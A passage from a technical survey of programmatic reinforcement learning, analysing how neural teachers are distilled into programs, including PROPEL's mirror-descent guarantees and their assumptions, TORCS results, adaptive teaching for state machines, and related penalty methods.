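| Teacher | 98.2% |
| Student without memory | 44.4% |
| Student that sees the last ten puck observations | 86.0% |
| Student with a simple linear memory | 98.3% |
| Student with a standard nonlinear memory (GRU) | 97.8% |

Three further tests support the conclusion that lack of memory caused the low score. First, Fan and Obst checked that the teacher used its memory. Erasing that memory at the moment the puck disappeared cut the teacher's saves from 96.0% to 50.2%. They also built pairs of shots that look identical when the puck disappears but head for opposite sides of the goal. A deterministic student without memory has to begin the same way for both, and such students saved 50.9% of these shots, or about one in each pair. Finally, they trained a policy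 without memory on reward, with no teacher. It saved 90.7% of shots when the puck stayed visible and 33.3% when the puck was hidden for 400 milliseconds, so imitation can't be the only cause of the low score.

An early trial shows why the matched procedure matters. One student with memory saved 67.1% of shots even when the puck stayed visible, because it had learned only from the teacher's own episodes. After one round of training on labelled student episodes, the same kind of student saved 98.7%. Without that round, someone could easily have blamed the student's design for the low save rate.

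The study covers one task and one teacher, and the students with memory all score too close to 100% to rank with much confidence. Matched comparisons are also easier with networks, because gradient descent can train all of them, whereas adding a rule to a program's grammar changes both which programs can be written and how hard they are to find.

### What a convincing measurement needs

When the student is a program, the most useful addition to a table of teacher and student returns is a strong reference program in the same language, with the same inputs, size limit, library functions and kind of `if`. On small tasks, the reference can be a provably optimal tree. On larger tasks, it can be the best program found by any method, as long as researchers present the result as a bound. Reporting how closely the reference agrees with the teacher would also help separate the effects of imitation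 from those of search.

A planted teacher, which is itself a program in the student's language, tests the search directly. A perfect imitator then exists, so any remaining shortfall must come from search or sampling. The pendulum experiment with a hand-written teacher was a small test of this kind. A test with programs as large as a task requires would show whether the search can be trusted at that size.

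Comparisons between languages also need equal numbers of teacher queries, equal search time, several independent runs, and test episodes that weren't used to choose the programs. Another check is to compare a language with an extension of it. The larger language contains every program in the smaller one, so its best program can't be worse. If the distilled program gets less reward in the larger language, the extra loss comes from imitation or search.

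Repeating the distillation with several equally good teachers would show how much of the program's shortfall depends on which teacher it imitates.

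## How does PROPEL keep the neural teacher close to the programs?

A network trained on reward alone may learn high-reward behaviour that no short program can copy. PROPEL, which Verma and colleagues introduced in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, makes this less likely by building each teacher from the current program plus a small neural correction. The method trains the correction on reward, turns the corrected policy back into a program by imitation, and repeats the process from the new program. NDPS and VIPER, by contrast, distil a finished network only once.

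### Mirror descent

PROPEL is a version of mirror descent, an optimisation method whose simplest case is gradient descent with projection. Gradient descent lowers the value of a function by repeatedly stepping in the direction in which it falls fastest. If only some points are allowed, a step may lead to a forbidden one. The method then moves to the nearest allowed point, called the projection, and takes the next step from there.

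Suppose the cost is $(x-3)^2$ and $x$ may not exceed 2. At $x=0$ the slope is −6, so a gradient step with step size 0.4 leads to $x=2.4$. The nearest allowed point is 2, which is also the allowed point with the lowest cost.

Mirror descent extends this to other measures of distance. One chooses a bowl-shaped function $R$ and measures the distance between $u$ and $v$ by

$$D_R(u,v) = R(u) - R(v) - \langle \nabla R(v),\, u-v\rangle ,$$

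which is how far $R(u)$ lies above a straight-line extrapolation from $v$. With $R(u)=\tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2$, this is half the ordinary squared distance, and mirror descent becomes the step-and-project procedure above. Verma and colleagues mainly use this choice.

In PROPEL, the points are policies and the allowed points are programs. Each policy is a function from states to numerical actions, so adding two policies means adding their actions in every state. This works for steering and acceleration but not for actions such as "jump" and "duck", which have no sum.

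Even when a program has no usable gradient in its own parameters, we can consider how slightly raising or lowering its action in each state would change the cost. PROPEL uses a network to find these small changes to the actions.

### One round of PROPEL

PROPEL starts from a program $\pi$, and each round has three steps:

1. **Train a correction.** Hold $\pi$ fixed and create a network $f$ with random weights. The teacher is $h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts $f$ to lower the cost of driving with $h$. If the program sets the accelerator to 0.30, the network outputs 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the teacher sets it to 0.35.
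2. **Project.** Let $h$ drive, and fit a program to its actions. Then refine the program with DAgger, using $h$ as the teacher.
3. **Repeat.** Use the new program as $\pi$ in the next round.

The projection step can use an NDPS-style search or fit a tree. It can also reuse states from earlier rounds by relabeling them with the new teacher, which saves driving time. PROPEL can start from a network instead of a program, and it then projects the network first. Verma and colleagues describe NDPS and VIPER as versions of PROPEL that stop after this first projection.

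Each round creates a new network, so only the program carries over. If a correction contains something useful that the language can't express, the projection loses it and the next network has to learn it again.

*Imitation-Projected Policy Gradient for Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier preprint of the same work by Verma, Le and colleagues, justified the projection step by pointing to existing program synthesis tools. A conference reviewer objected that this didn't explain why projecting onto programs should be easier than searching among them. The published version adds that imitation tends to be easier than reinforcement learning in long tasks, and that direct program search had often failed in earlier work.

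### Why the teacher stays within reach

The current program $\pi$ is in the language $\Pi$, so the program nearest to the teacher can't be further away than $\pi$ is:

$$\min_{\pi' \in \Pi} \lVert h - \pi' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h - \pi \rVert \;=\; \lambda \lVert f \rVert .$$

If the network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the teacher's action differs from the program's by at most $\lambda$ in each dimension, whereas a network trained separately has no such limit.

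The car-and-obstacle example shows how this can help. A single sideways move $a$ must satisfy $|x+a| \ge 0.5$ from all four starting positions, $x = -0.2$, $-0.1$, $0.1$ and $0.2$. Copying a teacher that went round the nearer side gave $a=0$, which always crashes.

Now suppose PROPEL starts from $a=0.4$ and the correction can change the move by up to 0.3. Assume training adds the full 0.3 wherever this turns a crash into a pass, and nothing elsewhere.

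| Round | Program | Its crashes | Teacher's moves, from left to right | Nearest program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2 of 4 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2 of 4 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0 of 4 | – | – |

The correction can't change the first program's move by the 0.7 or more needed to pass on the left from the two left-hand positions. Both teachers therefore pass on the right from all four positions, and a constant can copy this behavior well enough.

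Starting from $a=0$ fails. The correction can help only at the two outer positions, where it adds −0.3 on the left and 0.3 on the right. These two values average to zero, so the projection returns $a=0$ again. Keeping the teacher close to the program makes the result depend on the starting program.

Similar actions also don't guarantee a similar return. In the first round, the new program's move of 0.55 is within 0.15 of the teacher's at every position, but the program crashes from two of those positions and the teacher never crashes.

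### When the steps are too small

If $x$ in the earlier cost $(x-3)^2$ has to be a whole number, a gradient step from $x=0$ with step size 0.05 leads to 0.3, which rounds back to 0. Every later step does the same, so the method never gets closer to 3.

Programs can have the same problem. Let $\Delta$ be the distance from $\pi$ to the nearest program that behaves differently. For any such program $\pi'$,

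$$\lVert h-\pi'\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert \pi'-\pi\rVert - \lVert h-\pi\rVert \;\ge\; \Delta - \lambda\lVert f\rVert .$$

If $\lambda\lVert f\rVert$ is less than $\Delta/2$, the right-hand side is greater than $\lambda\lVert f\rVert$, so the old program is closer to the teacher than any other program is. An exact projection then returns the old program, however much better the teacher drives. The next round's network might learn a different correction, but the program still won't change if that correction is just as small. Raising $\lambda$ allows longer steps, but it also lets the teacher do more things the language can't express.

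How serious this is depends on the language. A PID controller's constants vary continuously, so it always has close neighbours. Adding an `if` can also be a small change, as long as the two branches do nearly the same thing. For example, PROPEL found an accelerator program for TORCS that uses the same three gains in both branches but aims for an engine speed of 0.45 near the centre line and 0.39 elsewhere. Replacing one sensor with another usually changes the program's behaviour much more, so PROPEL may struggle to make such a replacement in small steps.

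Verma and colleagues report consistent improvement over successive rounds in the TORCS experiments, so PROPEL did not get stuck at its starting program there.

### What the main theorem guarantees

Let $\pi^*$ be the program in the language with the lowest expected cost $J$, and let $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ be the programs from $T$ rounds. With a suitable step size, Verma and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbf{E}\Bigl[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(\pi_t)\Bigr] - J(\pi^*) = O\Bigl(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac1T+\epsilon} + \beta\Bigr).$$

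The left-hand side is the expected regret, which is how much more the programs cost on average than the best program. The right-hand side depends on four quantities:

- $T$ is the number of rounds.
- $\sigma$ measures the random noise in the estimated gradient, which comes from a limited number of drives.
- $\beta$ is the gradient's systematic error, or bias, which averaging over more drives doesn't remove.
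- $\epsilon$ is the projection error, the distance between the program the search returns and the program that is truly nearest to the teacher.

This $\epsilon$ is zero if the search finds the program nearest to the teacher, even when the language can't express the teacher exactly. It therefore doesn't measure how well the program copies the teacher.

The proof gives a more detailed bound. With ordinary squared distance and step size $\eta$, it is

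$$\frac{D^2}{\eta T} + \frac{\epsilon D}{\eta} + \eta\,(\sigma^2 + L_J^2) + \beta D ,$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between any two programs and $L_J$ is the most the cost can change per unit of distance. The first term shrinks with more rounds. The second is the projection error divided by the step size, so a given imitation error does more damage when the steps are small. The third grows with the step size, because long steps amplify errors in the gradient. Choosing $\eta = \sqrt{(1/T+\epsilon)/\sigma^2}$ balances these terms and gives the shorter formula, as long as $L_J$ is not much larger than $\sigma$.

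If $\sigma=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound, ignoring constants, is about 0.14 after 100 rounds and never falls below 0.1. Halving that limit requires cutting the projection error $\epsilon$ to a quarter of its value.

Regret compares the programs with the best program in the language, so the teacher's return doesn't appear in the bound. If the best program takes a minute longer per lap than a good network, PROPEL can reach zero regret and still be a minute slower. The theorem therefore covers only the part of the distillation gap that comes from imitation and search, not the part that comes from the language. It also bounds the average regret over all rounds, while the algorithm returns the last program, so it would be safer to test the programs from every round and keep the best.

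A second theorem estimates how much data PROPEL needs. If each projection uses $M$ episodes of $H$ steps, the projection error falls roughly as $H/M + \sqrt{\log(T/\delta)/M}$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Verma and colleagues warn that the gradient noise can grow exponentially with $H$ in the worst case. The theorem also assumes that programs are differentiable in their parameters, which another reviewer doubted was safe.

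Verma and colleagues also analyse the size of the correction. If $L$ limits how quickly the cost's gradient changes, their bound is

$$O\Bigl(\lambda\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac1T+\epsilon} + \lambda^2L^2\Bigr).$$

The first term reflects a real advantage of small corrections: training is less noisy when the fixed program determines most of the action. But both terms go to zero as $\lambda$ does, even though at $\lambda=0$ the teacher is identical to the program and nothing can improve. The formula therefore can't be right for arbitrarily small $\lambda$, so it doesn't help in choosing $\lambda$.

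### Do the assumptions hold?

The main theorem assumes that the cost is convex over the space of policies, meaning that the average of two policies never has a higher cost than the average of their costs. The obstacle example violates this assumption because the policies $a=-1$ and $a=1$ both avoid every crash, but their average, $a=0$, crashes every time.

The assumption also fails for random policies. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that the return need not be concave in a policy's action probabilities, which is the same failure expressed as reward instead of cost. For example, if a task pays 1 only when the agent chooses correctly twice in a row, an agent that chooses correctly with probability $p$ each time has an expected return of $p^2$. At $p=0.5$ the return is 0.25, but concavity would require at least 0.5, the average of the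 returns at $p=0$ and $p=1$.

Agarwal and colleagues show that policy-gradient methods can sometimes do without this assumption. If training covers the states an optimal policy visits, then a policy that no small change can improve is nearly optimal. Their proof assumes that the policy can change its action in each state independently. A short program can't do that, because changing one constant affects its actions in many states.

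The theorem also assumes that the set of programs is convex, meaning that the average of two programs is another program in the language. Convexity ensures that projecting a policy never moves it further from the best program. In the whole-number example, where the set isn't convex, the point 0.3 is 2.7 away from the best answer, but its projection, 0, is 3 away.

Some parts of the TORCS language do have this property. Averaging the gains of two PID controllers with the same sensor and target gives another controller whose output is the average of theirs. Small decision trees don't have it, because if one tree splits a reading at 0.3 and another at 0.6, their average generally has three output values and needs a third leaf.

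Verma and colleagues suggest making the set convex by choosing among programs at random. If a new program is chosen at every time step, however, the return can fail to be concave in the mixing probabilities. *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with two controllers in which the return is $(3/4-\varepsilon/2)^2\,r$, where $\varepsilon$ is the weight on the first controller and $r$ is the reward. An equal mixture has a return of $0.25r$, which is lower than the average of the two controllers' separate returns, about $0.31r$.

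Choosing one program at random at the start of each episode avoids this problem, because the expected return is then exactly the weighted average of the programs' returns. But the resulting policy consists of several programs, which are harder to read and check than the single program that PROPEL's projection step looks for.

The projection error is also hard to control. Verma and colleagues bound it by assuming that DAgger uses a convex imitation loss. Neither the program search nor greedy tree fitting satisfies this condition, as with NDPS and VIPER, so a search might end up far from the nearest program.

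Because these assumptions do not hold, the theorem does not guarantee good results for any of the drivers that PROPEL produced. It still explains why the method might work, and it shows that projection error is worth measuring.

### Results on five tracks

Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL on five TORCS tracks, running each method 25 times per track with different random seeds. A run's score was its best lap time in a three-lap race, and a run that crashed before completing a lap counted as infinitely slow. They trained their neural driver for 600 episodes per track with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. PROPEL also used DDPG to train its corrections, because drivers trained with two common alternatives couldn't complete the tracks.

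The table gives the median lap time in seconds, followed by the share of runs that crashed. "Crash" means more than half the runs failed.

| Driver | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 312.92 (0%) | 322.59 (0%) | 244.19 (0%) | 340.29 (0%) | 402.89 (0%) |
| DDPG network | 78.82 (24%) | 89.71 (28%) | 101.06 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
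| NDPS program | 108.25 (24%) | 126.80 (28%) | 163.25 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 93.67 (4%) | 119.17 (4%) | 147.28 (12%) | 124.58 (16%) | 256.59 (16%) |
| VIPER tree | 83.60 (24%) | 87.53 (28%) | 110.57 (40%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| PROPEL tree | 78.33 (4%) | 79.39 (4%) | 109.83 (16%) | 118.80 (24%) | 236.01 (36%) |

PROPEL's programs were faster than NDPS's on every track, and its trees were faster than VIPER's, though by only 0.74 seconds on Aalborg. On G-Track and E-Road, PROPEL's trees had better medians than the networks.

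The crash rates complicate this comparison. NDPS and VIPER crashed exactly as often as DDPG on all five tracks, which suggests that they failed when their teachers did. PROPEL started from the hand-written controller in the first row, which was very slow but never crashed. On Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, most runs of NDPS and VIPER probably had no competent teacher to copy, so those results are weak evidence of how well either method distils a competent teacher.

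Crashes also affect the medians. With 25 runs, the median is the 13th fastest. On Aalborg, ten NDPS runs crashed, so its median of 163.25 seconds is the 13th fastest time among 15 finishers. Three PROPEL runs crashed, so its median of 147.28 seconds is the 13th fastest among 22. Some of the 16-second difference therefore comes from comparing one of NDPS's slowest finishers with a middling PROPEL finisher.

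### How much of the gain comes from a closer teacher?

Verma and colleagues presented PROPEL at NeurIPS, which published the paper's three reviews. One reviewer noticed that PROPEL always started from the hand-written controller and asked whether it could start from a DDPG network and improve on it. The reviewer also asked which network NDPS and VIPER had copied and how many seeds the experiments used. The published paper gives the number of seeds and includes results for PROPEL started from DDPG.

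| Driver | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROPEL program, from DDPG | 97.76 (12%) | 108.06 (8%) | 140.48 (48%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |
| PROPEL tree, from DDPG | 78.47 (16%) | 85.46 (4%) | crash (56%) | crash (68%) | crash (92%) |

Most of PROPEL's advantage on the two hardest tracks disappears. It crashes there as often as DDPG does, so the hand-written controller seems to explain why the original version could finish. Both kinds of student also crashed more often than DDPG on Aalborg.

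The programs are still faster on the other three tracks. Those that started from DDPG were about 10% faster than NDPS's on G-Track, 15% on E-Road and 14% on Aalborg. The Aalborg result is stronger than it looks, because 12 of the 25 runs crashed. The median is therefore the slowest of the 13 that finished, and it is still faster than NDPS's 13th fastest. The trees gained less. They were about five seconds faster than VIPER's on G-Track and two on E-Road, and most crashed on Aalborg.

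Two simpler tasks, MountainCar and Pendulum, are a cleaner test because the neural networks did well on them and the hand-written controllers did poorly. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb a hill, and in Pendulum, the controller has to swing a pendulum upright. Each score is an average over 25 seeds, and higher is better.

| Driver | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 0.59 | −875.53 |
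| DDPG network | 97.16 | −132.70 |
| NDPS program | 66.98 | −435.71 |
| PROPEL program | 95.63 | −187.71 |
| VIPER tree | 64.86 | −394.11 |
| PROPEL tree | 96.56 | −139.09 |

PROPEL's starting point can't explain its advantage here, since it started from something far worse than a DDPG network. If PROPEL and VIPER used trees of the same kind and size, VIPER's language accounts for at most 0.60 of the 32.30 points it lost on MountainCar and at most 6.39 of the 261.41 it lost on Pendulum, and imitation and search account for the rest.

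This is good evidence that repeated correction and projection can work better than distilling once. It is weaker evidence that keeping the teacher close is the reason, because PROPEL also keeps learning from reward after its first program, while VIPER and NDPS copy a fixed network. PROPEL also projects many times, which gives the program search more chances to find a good program.

The fixed program may also make reinforcement learning easier, because the network only adjusts a working controller instead of learning to drive from scratch. During training on TORCS, PROPEL crashed far less often than DDPG. Some of PROPEL's advantage could therefore come from having a more reliable teacher, even if staying close to the programs didn't make the teacher easier to copy.

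Other reviewers' concerns also remain. One thought that TORCS, though important, was not enough for a convincing evaluation. Another strongly supported the paper by Verma and colleagues but asked for comparisons with earlier reinforcement learning methods based on mirror descent. The conference's summary of the reviews described the paper as borderline but recommended acceptance.

Varying $\lambda$ would test the explanation directly. Each version of PROPEL would start from the same program and have the same number of training episodes and projections, with only the permitted size of the correction changing. Researchers would record each teacher's distance from its nearest known program and the return lost in each projection. If closeness matters, larger corrections should produce better teachers but lose more return when PROPEL turns them into programs. A second comparison could use the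 whole training budget to train one large correction to the hand-written controller, then distil the corrected controller once. If the resulting program did as well as PROPEL's, most of the benefit would come from the starting controller.

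## How can a teacher change its behaviour to suit its student?

PROPEL keeps its teacher close to the programs by limiting the size of the neural correction. A looser method lets the teacher do anything but penalises it for behaving in ways the student can't match. Let $R(h)$ be the return of a teacher $h$, and let $D(h,\pi)$ measure how much it differs from the current student $\pi$. Training then looks for the teacher with the highest value of

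$$R(h) - c\,D(h,\pi),$$

where the weight $c$ sets how much agreement is worth. The student learns to imitate this teacher, the teacher adjusts to the new student, and the two steps repeat.

The teacher may lose some return this way, but there is a limit to how much. Let $h_0$ be the teacher with the highest return and $h_c$ the teacher with the highest penalised score. On the penalised score, $h_c$ does at least as well as $h_0$, which rearranges to

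$$R(h_0) - R(h_c) \;\le\; c\,\bigl[D(h_0,\pi) - D(h_c,\pi)\bigr].$$

A teacher can help its student a great deal by giving up a little reward. In the example of the two roads, the teacher loses only 5 more points on the long, safe road than on the narrow one, where every program falls. Penalizing the teacher by more than 5 points for driving where no program can imitate it makes the long road its best choice. A program that copies the teacher's turn then loses 15 points instead of 100.

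### Plans instead of a network

Inala and colleagues developed this idea for state machines and called it adaptive teaching. Their teacher is a collection of plans rather than a neural network. They compute each plan for one starting situation, using a simulation model. For the boxed-in car, a plan might be to drive forward and left for 1.2 seconds, reverse to the right for 0.9 seconds, and so on until the car is out.

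Each plan is a list of segments, and each segment applies one action rule for a fixed time. The rules come from the same grammar as the student's, so a mode of the state machine could carry out any segment. Unlike a state machine, a plan has no conditions and never returns to an earlier mode, so it only works from its own starting point. But it is much easier to optimise, because the search can handle each start separately and adjust the actions and durations smoothly. The method adjusts a segment's duration by keeping the number of simulation steps fixed and varying their length.

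The reward $R$ subtracts the final distance from the goal and any safety violations along the way, so a perfect run scores 0. For each start $x_k$, the teacher looks for the plan $\tau_k$ that maximises

$$\lambda R(\tau) + \log p(\tau \mid \pi, x_k),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the current student would carry out that plan. In this formula, $\lambda$ is a weight on reward. Inala and colleagues set it to 100 in all their experiments. At that setting, the teacher accepts a loss of 0.01 in reward only if the student is at least 2.7 times as likely to carry out the worse plan.

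For $p$ to be useful, the student has to be slightly random during training, although the finished program is deterministic. Each of the student's constants, such as a steering angle or a threshold, is the centre of a bell curve from which it draws a new value whenever it enters a mode. A deterministic student would give almost every plan a probability of zero, so the teacher couldn't distinguish plans the student can nearly reproduce from those it can't come close to.

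Computing $p$ exactly is impractical, so the teacher instead runs the student many times from the given start, scores each run by $p\,e^{\lambda R}$, and keeps the ten best. It then improves its plan by gradient steps, with a term that holds the plan near those ten runs. Keeping more than ten did not reduce the number of rounds the method needed.

### From plans to a state machine

The student now has to find a state machine that could have produced all the plans. The difficulty is that nobody knows which segment belongs to which mode. With ten plans of ten segments each and four modes, there are $4^{100}$ possible assignments, or about $10^{60}$. Inala and colleagues use expectation maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating the assignment and improving the machine:

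1. **Assign segments to modes.** For each segment and mode, calculate how likely the mode's rule is to produce the segment's action, and how likely its switching conditions are to become true just as the segment ends. Multiply the two and rescale the results so that they add up to 1 across the modes.
2. **Update the actions.** Set each mode's constants to the average over all segments, weighted by those probabilities. If three segments steer at 0.4, 0.3 and −0.4, and belong to a mode with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the mode's new steering angle is about 0.31.
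3. **Find the switching conditions.** For each pair of modes, look for a condition that becomes true when the teacher switched, and not before.

The third step searches over small decision trees whose leaves are "switch" and "don't switch". It begins with a single leaf and replaces one leaf at a time with a test on one reading. To choose each test, it tries every reading and both directions of the inequality, fits the threshold numerically, and keeps the best result. The search is greedy, like CART, but slow, so each round repeats the first two steps several times and then runs the search once.

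Both the teacher and the student are maximising the same sum,

$$\sum_k \bigl[\lambda R(\tau_k) + \log p(\tau_k \mid \pi, x_k)\bigr].$$

The teacher and student take turns, with the teacher changing only the plans and the student changing only the machine. If both solved their problems exactly for the same set of starts, the sum could never fall from one round to the next, but it could still stop rising before it reached its maximum, at a point where neither can improve it alone.

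In one parking run with two starts, the teacher's plans scored a perfect 0 in the first round, and the student's most likely attempts scored −0.30 and −0.36. In the second round, the teacher's plans were closer to the student's behaviour and still scored 0, and the student's attempts improved to −0.15 and −0.04.

### The obstacle again

The car-and-obstacle example shows how this alternation can succeed or get stuck. The student needs one constant move $a$ with $|x+a| \ge 0.5$ from all four positions, $x = -0.2$, $-0.1$, $0.1$ and $0.2$. If the student's training moves have a fixed spread around its constant and $\lambda$ is large, the teacher's best plan from each position is the safe move nearest to that constant. The constant that best fits the four plans is their average.

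| Round | Student's move | Its crashes | Teacher's moves, from left to right | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3 of 4 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 2 of 4 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.575, 0.575 | 0.6125 |
| 4 | 0.6125 | 1 of 4 | 0.7, 0.6125, 0.6125, 0.6125 | 0.634 |

The fixed teacher went round the nearer side, but this teacher goes right from all four positions because the student already tends to go right.

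From the fourth round on, only the leftmost position still needs correcting, and each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.7. The student therefore approaches 0.7 without reaching it, and crashes from that position every time. A safety margin solves this problem. If the teacher clears the obstacle by an extra 0.05, the student approaches 0.75 instead and reaches 0.701 in the fifth round, which is enough to avoid a crash from every starting position.

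As with PROPEL, a student that starts from $a=0$ never moves, even with the safety margin, because the teacher's nearest safe moves (−0.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.3) average to zero. A student that starts anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 also gets stuck at 0. The method is local, since it improves the student's current strategy but doesn't check whether a different one would be easier for a constant to follow. Several runs from different starting values would avoid the problem here, though they would take more computation for a real state machine.

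### The original experiments

Inala and colleagues tested adaptive teaching mainly on six tasks, with test conditions that were harder than the training conditions, or at least different. A run succeeded if it stayed safe and reached the goal. They measured each success rate over 1,000 runs. A round is one teacher step and one student step.

| Task | Training | Test | Modes | Rounds | All test runs succeeded? |
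|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | gap of 12–13.5 m | 11–12 m | 3 | 2 | yes |
| Quadcopter, visible obstacles | 40 m course | 80 m | 2 | 13 | no |
| Quadcopter, hidden obstacles | 60 m course | 120 m | 2 | 4 | no |
| Pendulum | mass of 1–1.5 kg | 1.5–5 kg | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Cart-pole | 5 s, pole length 0.5 | 300 s, length 1.0 | 2 | 8 | yes |
| Swimming robot | segment length 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 2 | yes |

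The quadcopters collided on some runs, but only towards the end of the longer course. Neural networks trained with PPO mostly did well in training but badly in testing, although they also coped with the heavier pendulum and the shorter swimmer. On the parking task, widening the range of training gaps at first improved the network's test performance, then reduced it because the network no longer learned the training task well.

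The most relevant comparison for adaptive teaching is with a numerical search that optimised state machines for reward without a teacher. Those machines performed poorly even in training. One likely reason is that the search had to find constants that worked for many starting states at once, while the teacher could solve for each starting state separately.

Inala and colleagues also edited the parking program by hand. They raised one steering angle to its maximum and let the car come within 0.1 of its neighbours before changing direction. They describe these edits as improvements, and found no straightforward way to make such changes to a neural network.

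These results come from the best of five training runs, chosen by performance on the training task. That is a reasonable way to pick a program to use, but it doesn't show how often the method works.

### The parking task, five years later

Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the parking experiment with 30 state machines and reported the results for all of them. For comparison, they trained 15 small deep Q-networks (DQN), which had done better in early trials than networks trained with PPO or DDPG. They tested each policy on 100 starts with gaps like those used in training and 100 with narrower gaps.

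| | State machines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved all 100 training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in testing | 16% | 18% |

The same two machines solved every start in both training and testing. The other 28 solved an average of about 21% of starts in training and 10% in testing, so adaptive teaching usually failed to produce a machine that could do even the training task.

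Two machines written in the language solved all 200 starts, so the language can't explain the other machines' failures on those starts. The plans, the grouping into modes or the search for switching conditions must have gone wrong. An alternation that can get stuck early would produce this pattern of a few complete successes and many poor results, but Rajabpour and colleagues did not trace the individual failures.

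Choosing the best of five runs explains only part of the difference from the original result. If each run has a 2 in 30 chance of complete success, at least one of five will succeed about 29% of the time. Inala and colleagues may have been lucky, or their setup may have differed in some detail.

Rajabpour and colleagues note that the machines' success rate fell by only 10 percentage points between training and testing, compared with 68 for the networks. This comparison makes the machines look better than it should, since the success rate of a policy that mostly fails in training has little room to fall. A fairer point in their favour is that both machines with a perfect training score also had a perfect test score, while none of the six networks with a perfect training score did. Someone able to do 30 runs could therefore have used the training results to pick a machine that worked, though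 two machines are very few to support a general rule.

### Similar penalties for other students

Adaptive teaching resembles guided policy search, which uses planned movements to train neural controllers. *Variational Policy Search via Trajectory Optimization* (Levine and Koltun, 2013) describes a version in which the teacher adjusts a movement to lower its cost minus the log-probability that the student would take the same actions, which penalises actions the student is unlikely to take. The student, a small network with 63 to 246 parameters, learned to control a simulated swimmer and a two-legged walker.

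An earlier version of guided policy search took its examples from one fixed movement, which helps only if the network can reproduce it. A network with five hidden units trained this way never learned to walk, because it would have needed a modified movement. Levine and Koltun report that their adapting teacher produced successful policies on both tasks. The two versions also differ in how they use the examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, but the failure is what one would expect if the network was too small to reproduce the movement.

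A teacher can also adapt without any retraining, by changing the answers it gives. He, Daumé and Eisner (2012), in *Imitation Learning by Coaching*, modified DAgger in this way. Instead of labelling each state with the best action, a coach labels it with

$$\arg\max_a \; \lambda_i\,\text{score}_i(s,a) - L(s,a),$$

where $L$ is the loss from taking the action and the score is high for actions that the current student already tends to choose. Here $\lambda_i$ is a weight on agreement, not on reward. Suppose the best action has a loss of 0 and a score of 0.1, while another has a loss of 0.2 and a score of 0.9. The coach recommends the easier action whenever $\lambda_i$ is above 0.25. He and colleagues started the weight at 1 and divided it by about 2.7 each round, so it went from 1 to 0.37 to 0.14, and in this example the coach would switch to the best action in the third of those rounds.

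Their student was a linear classifier rather than a program. It chose which measurements to take before classifying an example, and the teacher, unlike the student, knew the correct class in advance. On three data sets, coaching gave a better balance of accuracy and measurement cost than DAgger in almost all settings, and the student improved more steadily. The student still performed far worse than the teacher, which He and colleagues attribute to the limits of linear policies.

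Their theorem gives the same form of bound as DAgger's, but with the student's error measured against the coach's labels, which should be easier to match. This advantage is temporary because the proof requires the coach to give the teacher's own answers in all but a fixed number of rounds. As the rounds continue, the average error therefore approaches what it would have been with the teacher's labels. Coaching can make a good student easier to find, but it does not remove a representation gap. Levine and Koltun changed their weights in the opposite direction. They gave cost the most weight at first, to encourage exploration, and reduced that weight to a tenth over 50 rounds, so agreement with the student counted for relatively more at the end.

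### Training a network to resemble a small tree

One of these penalties depends on the student's size instead of its disagreement with the teacher. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) observed that networks with very different weights often predict equally well, so training can favour one that a small decision tree can approximate. During training, their method fits a tree to the network's current predictions and adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the average number of tests the tree makes per input.

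Fitting a tree involves discrete choices, so the penalty has no gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network to estimate the number of tests from the main network's weights. Its training examples were weights from recent training steps and random weights. They could then train the main network using the gradient of that estimate. They refitted the estimator only once every 25 passes through the data, which kept the extra training time to a few percent.

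The student here is symbolic, but the tasks involved prediction, such as forecasting the outcomes of patients with sepsis or HIV and recognising speech sounds. For trees that needed only 2 to 10 tests per patient, the penalised networks predicted sepsis outcomes better than networks with ordinary weight penalties, by 0.05 to 0.1 in AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A specialist in sepsis treatment found one of the trees sensible and noticed odd predictions in another. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) suggests that where one small tree fits badly, a separate tree can be penalised for each of several regions that people can recognise.

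Even with the penalty, the trees disagreed with their networks on 7% to 19% of test cases. That may be acceptable for a doctor who wants a rough idea of how a network works, but it may not be for control, as Garrido-Merchán's cart-pole rule lists showed. Wu and colleagues did not use the trees to control anything, so their results don't show whether the penalty would produce a better programmatic policy.

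### Teachers that keep the camera in view

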